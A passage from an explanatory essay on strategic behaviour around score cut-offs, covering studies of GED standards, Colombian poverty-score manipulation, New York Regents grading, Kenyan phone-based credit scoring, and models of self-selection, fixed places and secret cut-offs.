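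Lowering the GED pass rate by 6 percentage points reduced the high-school dropout rate by 1.3 points. The share of final-year students who failed to graduate fell by 3 points more in the states that had to raise their standards than in other states. The effects were larger for students from minority groups, who tended to be older for their grade and so freer to leave.

The higher bar therefore seems to have moved some students from an easy route to a harder one. People who studied for the GED typically spent about 32 hours on it, while a school year has more than 1,000 hours of classes. The opposite happened in California, where the high-school graduation rate fell by 3 points more than in the rest of the country when the state began offering the GED to civilians in 1974.

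These results don't show what happens when the only route becomes harder. Costrell cites Jonathan Jacobson's study of states that introduced minimum tests for high school graduation. The weakest fifth of students did better afterwards, but the middle three fifths did worse. *Performance Standards in Need-Based Student Aid* (Scott-Clayton and Schudde, 2016) found that researchers had paid almost no attention to the academic standards college students must meet to keep federal aid, although these rules had existed for nearly 40 years.

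A rise in failures alone doesn't show that people have given up. Betts and Costrell distinguish sorting, where a higher standard fails people whose work hasn't changed, from a loss of incentive. In the running example, raising the cut-off from 60 to 70 turns away 100 more people in either case. If nobody responds to the cut-off, the extra failures are pure sorting and nobody's quality changes. If everyone who responds improves, the 100 people who start between 40 and 50 stop trying, and there are 75 fewer good applicants.

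### Telling improvement from faking

An institution can check whether added points reflect real improvement by tracking how the people it accepts perform. Many of those at or just above the cut-off raised their scores to get there, while those further up had no need to. If the group near the cut-off does much worse than its scores predict, many of its members probably faked their gains.

| Cut-off | Good applicants among the 200 at the cut-off, if they faked | If they improved | Good applicants just above the cut-off |
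|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 70 | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison has to allow for higher scorers doing better anyway. With a cut-off of 50, even applicants who really improve do worse on average than people scoring between 50 and 60, 75% of whom are good. The institution should therefore look at how outcomes change with the score among people above the cut-off, and use that trend to predict outcomes at the cut-off.

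If the cut-off is 60 and 80% of the people at the cut-off turn out to be good, then 60% of them improved and 40% faked. The formula for a mixed group gives a best cut-off of about 66. The estimated share who improved is much less precise when the cut-off is high, because most people who reach 70 were good already. With 200 people at the cut-off, its standard error is about 6 percentage points at 60 and about 12 at 70.

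An institution that has just raised its cut-off can make a more direct comparison. If the cut-off rose from 50 to 60, earlier applicants who scored 60 had no reason to aim for exactly that score. The institution can check whether new applicants who score 60 do as well as those earlier applicants did. This assumes that applicants haven't changed in other ways, and the institution has to follow them long enough to notice if any improvement fades.

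Lofstrom used a similar change to answer a different question, whether the GED certificate itself raises earnings. The study compared Texans who passed before the 1997 change with people who had the same scores but failed after it, and found no evidence that the certificate raised earnings.

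## How many applicants respond, and how soon?

The best cut-off depends on how many applicants respond, but most models assume that everyone does. Evidence from real cut-offs suggests that many people don't respond, that a response can build up over years, and that someone other than the applicant often changes the score.

### A poverty score in Colombia

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a national Census of the Poor, which gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, so faking here meant lowering the score. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people.

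Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, a difference that had not been clear before and that grew until 2003. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to look poor, and found no such difference. The recession of 1999 is therefore unlikely to explain why so many families scored just below the cut-off.

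They estimate that about 3 million people had false scores, and that this cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. About half of the people in the 1993 survey scored below 47, so those 3 million would be roughly a third of the people who should have scored above the cut-off.

Much of the evidence suggests that officials manipulate scores. One municipality recorded interviews on a single day with about 45,000 people who lived in different neighbourhoods but all had a score of 31 and gave the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The jump at the cut-off was also larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which is consistent with politicians trading eligibility for votes. Households can also manipulate their own scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found sizable bunching at a welfare cut-off in Georgia and attribute it to the households.

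When an official does the faking, the applicant's effort no longer limits how far a score can move. Those 45,000 people qualified by 16 points, so they would all still have qualified under a stricter cut-off of 40.

### Exam graders in New York

High school students in New York have to pass the Regents exams to graduate. The most important pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100, and for years teachers marked exams from their own school. Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

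In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.63 million of these exams, taken in New York City between 2003 and 2010. They estimate that teachers lifted about 6% of all scores over a pass mark, including 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short. Students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores.

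Every school seems to have done this to some extent, but the share of near misses that teachers lifted ranged from 24% at the 10th percentile of schools to 56% at the 90th. Dee and colleagues think teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Pressure on schools to improve results doesn't explain the practice, because the share was 60% before the city and federal accountability systems began and 42% afterwards.

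In 2011, the state stopped schools from re-marking exams that fell just short, and the faking dropped by about 80%. The rest disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking. The authorities stopped the faking without raising the pass mark.

Getting the extra points raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking the exams for an advanced diploma by about 10. Some students may have moved on without learning the basics that the harder courses required.

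### What bunching measures

To estimate how many scores someone has changed, Dee and colleagues first count the exams at each score. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores near the pass mark, and use it to predict how many exams would have received those scores without faking. The number of changed scores is the average of two differences:

½ × [(expected − actual, just below the line) + (actual − expected, at the line)].

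Dividing this by the number of exams expected near the line gives the share of people within reach who responded.

Suppose half the applicants in the running example fake, and the cut-off is 50. The curve predicts 200 people between 30 and 50, but only 100 remain there, and about 100 extra people appear at 50. The estimated share who fake is therefore 100 out of 200, or 50%.

The analyst has to know how far people can move their scores. Dee and colleagues could use New York's marking rules, which required a second marking of maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. To check the distance, the analyst can test whether the number of people missing below the line matches the number of extra people at it, as it did in New York. In the running example, an assumed distance of only five points would fail this check, because there would be about 100 extra people at the line but no more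 than 25 missing from the five points below it.

Even a careful estimate misses some kinds of response. If graders gave every student two extra points, the whole curve would shift and no spike would appear at the cut-off. Luck can also spread out the scores of applicants who were all aiming for the cut-off. A spike doesn't show who changed the scores, or whether applicants studied just enough to pass. It also excludes people who saw the cut-off and never applied.

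For these reasons, the 44% from New York measures what graders did in one setting, not a general rate of faking. With that share, the best cut-off in the running example would be about 58.

### An experiment with phones in Kenya

Some Kenyan lenders base credit scores on how people use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that imitates these lenders' products and tested it on 1,557 people. They first paid participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls in a week, to find out how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Average call length was easier to change than the variation in call length.

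They then offered rewards to people whose phone use resembled that of a certain type of person. One message promised up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant had a high income. Only some participants learned how the app guessed. Revealing the rule reduced the performance of standard algorithms by 23% on average. For algorithms that accounted for how hard each habit was to change, the loss was only about 8%.

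This is the most direct evidence that allowing for responses works on real people, but it concerns the weights in a score, not the height of a cut-off. People might also try harder for a large loan than for a small reward.

Borrowers seem to respond to real lenders. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons for saving in a digital account. Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026), in *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing*, found that riskier Kenyan borrowers saved more to raise their credit limits. Some of this may be a real improvement in creditworthiness, since borrowers can use their savings to repay.

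### Applicants who misjudge the effort

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the perfectly rational applicant with one who follows prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. Someone who minds losses more than they value gains may give up on a cut-off that would have been worth reaching. If an institution has raised its cut-off to stop this person from faking, it rejects good applicants unnecessarily, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. Under-defence is the opposite mistake, where applicants do more than the institution allowed for.

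They prove that either mistake reduces accuracy if it is large enough compared with the errors the rule would have made anyway. In the running example, if applicants feel each unit of effort as a larger loss than it is, their reach shrinks in proportion.

| How heavily applicants count effort | Reach | Best cut-off | Errors at the best cut-off | Errors at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its true cost | 20 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
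| 1.25 times | 16 | 66 | 50 | 58 |
| Twice | 10 | 60 | 50 | 100 |

Lv and colleagues mention people who react more strongly to losing $80 than to gaining $100, which implies that they weight losses more than 1.25 times as heavily as gains. A moderate cut-off can therefore be the most accurate choice even when all applicants respond, if they give up sooner than a rational applicant would.

When there is one published cut-off, such as 70, an applicant who scores 75 instead of 70 gets the same decision, so overshooting does harm only if fear of rejection makes people spend more than acceptance is worth. If that extra spending extended the reach to 24 points, a cut-off of 70 would produce 58 errors, as many as when the reach is 16.

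More generally, if the institution's estimate of the reach is wrong by d points, and d is no more than 10, adding the estimated reach to 50 leads to

50 + d²/2 errors.

Overestimating the reach is as harmful as underestimating it, so an institution that is unsure of the reach should add its average estimate, not a deliberately low or high one.

### When this year's rule changes next year's costs

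The cost of faking may depend on the institution's past decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the following years, demand and prices for test preparation fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

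In this model, a college sets its rule twice, once in each of two years. It knows how hard it is for applicants to fake in the first year, but has only a range for the second, and that range depends on the first year's rule. The college chooses the first rule by planning for the worst case in the range, then learns how hard faking actually is before it sets the second rule.

In simulations based partly on admissions data, a college that planned ahead was less accurate in the first year but had a lower total loss over the two years. The gain came partly from less uncertainty and partly from changing costs in a way that discouraged faking.

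The same reasoning has a limited effect on a single cut-off. If the institution in the running example learned next year's reach in time, it could add that reach to 50 and again make 50 errors, however large the reach was. But applicants' total spending at the harsh cut-off equals the value of five prizes for each point of reach, so it would rise from 100 prizes to 150 if the reach grew from 20 points to 30.

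Planning ahead improves accuracy if the institution can't learn the reach in time. Suppose its estimate for next year could be off by five points, which would add 12.5 errors. If a different rule this year reduced that to two points, next year's extra errors would fall to 2, so the change would be worthwhile if it added fewer than 10.5 errors this year.

### Fixed places

A university with a fixed number of places admits the highest scorers until it is full, so it doesn't directly choose its cut-off. The lowest successful score becomes the cut-off that next year's applicants try to beat. Sahoo and Wager model this process in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, assuming that applicants respond to the previous round's cut-off.

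Suppose the institution in the running example has 500 places. If nobody responds in the first year, the lowest successful score is 50. The next year, applicants aim just above 50, and more than 500 of them can score that high, so the lowest successful score rises slightly. It keeps rising each year until it is 70, which only the 500 people who started at 50 or above can reach. The institution ends up with the harsh cut-off without anyone having chosen it, and good applicants bear its full burden.

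If only a share s of applicants respond, the cut-off stops rising at

50 + 20s.

The cut-off is 60 if half of the applicants respond, and it is always within two points of the most accurate cut-off for the share who respond. The institution doesn't have to estimate how many people fake, because competition between applicants adjusts the cut-off. But this works only because the institution has about as many places as there are good applicants. With 300 places, the cut-off would start at 70 and rise to 90.

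The result also changes if some people can raise their scores further than others. Suppose half the applicants have a reach of 20 and the rest a reach of 10. The cut-off settles at 65, and the first group takes 275 of the 500 places, although both groups started with the same scores. Sahoo and Wager focus on this kind of difference because competition then changes who gets in.

The cut-off can fall as well as rise. If it reached 75, only the 450 people who started at 55 or above would try to meet it. The other 50 places would go to people with honest scores between 50 and 55, so the lowest successful score would drop to 50. Sahoo and Wager prove that the process settles when there are many applicants and luck plays a large enough part in scores. Luck helps because it makes applicants adjust their effort gradually as the cut-off moves, instead of suddenly giving up.

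### People who don't apply

Some people respond to a cut-off by not applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that screens candidates and then puts those who pass through a perfectly accurate trial. Candidates don't know whether they are good. They know only what share of those who passed the screening in their group turned out to be good, and they apply if that share is at least the cost of the trial divided by the value of the prize for succeeding in it.

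Raising the screening cut-off usually increases the share of good applicants among those who pass, so stricter screening can attract more applicants. In the running example without faking, 71% of those who pass a cut-off of 30 are good, compared with 83% at 40. If the trial costs 0.8 of a prize, nobody applies at 30 and everybody does at 40. This assumes that failing the screening costs nothing. If applying took a lot of work, a higher cut-off could put people off.

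A firm that understands this can improve its accuracy by choosing who applies. Horowitz and colleagues tested the idea by predicting income from census records, with candidates from four racial groups. They simulated the decisions to apply, using a trial cost of 0.7.

| How the firm sets its rule | Correct decisions about those who apply | Groups that apply, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores who will apply | 85.2% | 3.0 of 4 |
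| Adjusts only the cut-off | 87.4% | 2.1 of 4 |
| Adjusts the whole rule | 91.1% | 1.1 of 4 |

The most accurate rule was accurate because it made applying pointless for most groups, including their qualified members. An institution that counts errors only among its applicants would see this as an improvement. To limit the firm's power, Horowitz and colleagues suggest requiring it to pass the same share of each group. Groups then apply in order of their base rates, and a subsidy can bring in a group that would otherwise stay away.

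### Keeping the rule secret

If applicants don't know the cut-off, they can't aim for it. Cohen and colleagues study institutions that reveal only part of the rule. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, only applicants at 1.9 or above are good, and applicants can add up to 1 point. The best published cut-off is 2, but everyone who starts above 1 still gets in, so only 55% of decisions are correct.

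Suppose the institution reveals only that the cut-off is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Bad applicants who start below 1.8 raise their scores only to 1.8, because the last 0.2 points would cost twice as much as the extra 10% chance is worth. Good applicants need at most 0.1 points to reach 2, so they raise their scores to 2. The cut-off is actually 2, so every decision is correct. But applicants are wrong to think 1.8 is likely, and they might stop believing it after a few rounds in which everyone who scored 1.8 failed.

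Vague information can also work while misleading people less. The table shows what happens in the running example if the true cut-off is 50 and applicants consider every value in a range equally likely.

| What applicants know | Who fakes | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off is 50 | People from 30 to 50 | 200 |
| It is between 45 and 55 | People from 35 to 55 | 150 |
| It is between 40 and 60 | Nobody | 50 |

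The widest range removes the reason to fake in the same way as the published lottery over the same scores, but leads to 50 errors instead of 67. However, if applicants could narrow the range by just half a point at each end, they would have a reason to fake again, and errors would rise to 105.

Cohen and colleagues prove that hiding the cut-off completely never leads to more false positives than publishing it, provided the cut-off is at least as high as the score that separates good applicants from bad ones. Publishing the cut-off minimizes false negatives. A lender that fears defaults therefore has more reason to hide its cut-off than an aid agency that fears missing people in need.

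Colombia's experience shows that secrecy can limit manipulation without ending it. The jump at the cut-off appeared only after officials had the formula, but some mayors had already exploited the system by arranging many more interviews around elections. The government kept the formula for its second census secret, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating that census too.

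A secret rule also favours people who find out about it. Suppose half the applicants in the running example learn that the cut-off is 50, while the others believe it is somewhere from 40 to 60. The institution accepts 100 bad applicants from the informed half and about 12 from the other half, and all the good applicants it rejects are uninformed. Raising the secret cut-off to 60 would reduce total errors from 125 to 100, but it would reject 50 good applicants, all of them uninformed. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier research in which people learn about a rule from the results of others like themselves, so groups with less access to such results are treated less fairly.

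Publishing the rule removes this advantage. If the published rule allows for how people will respond, the loss may be as small as the one in the Kenyan experiment, about 8%.
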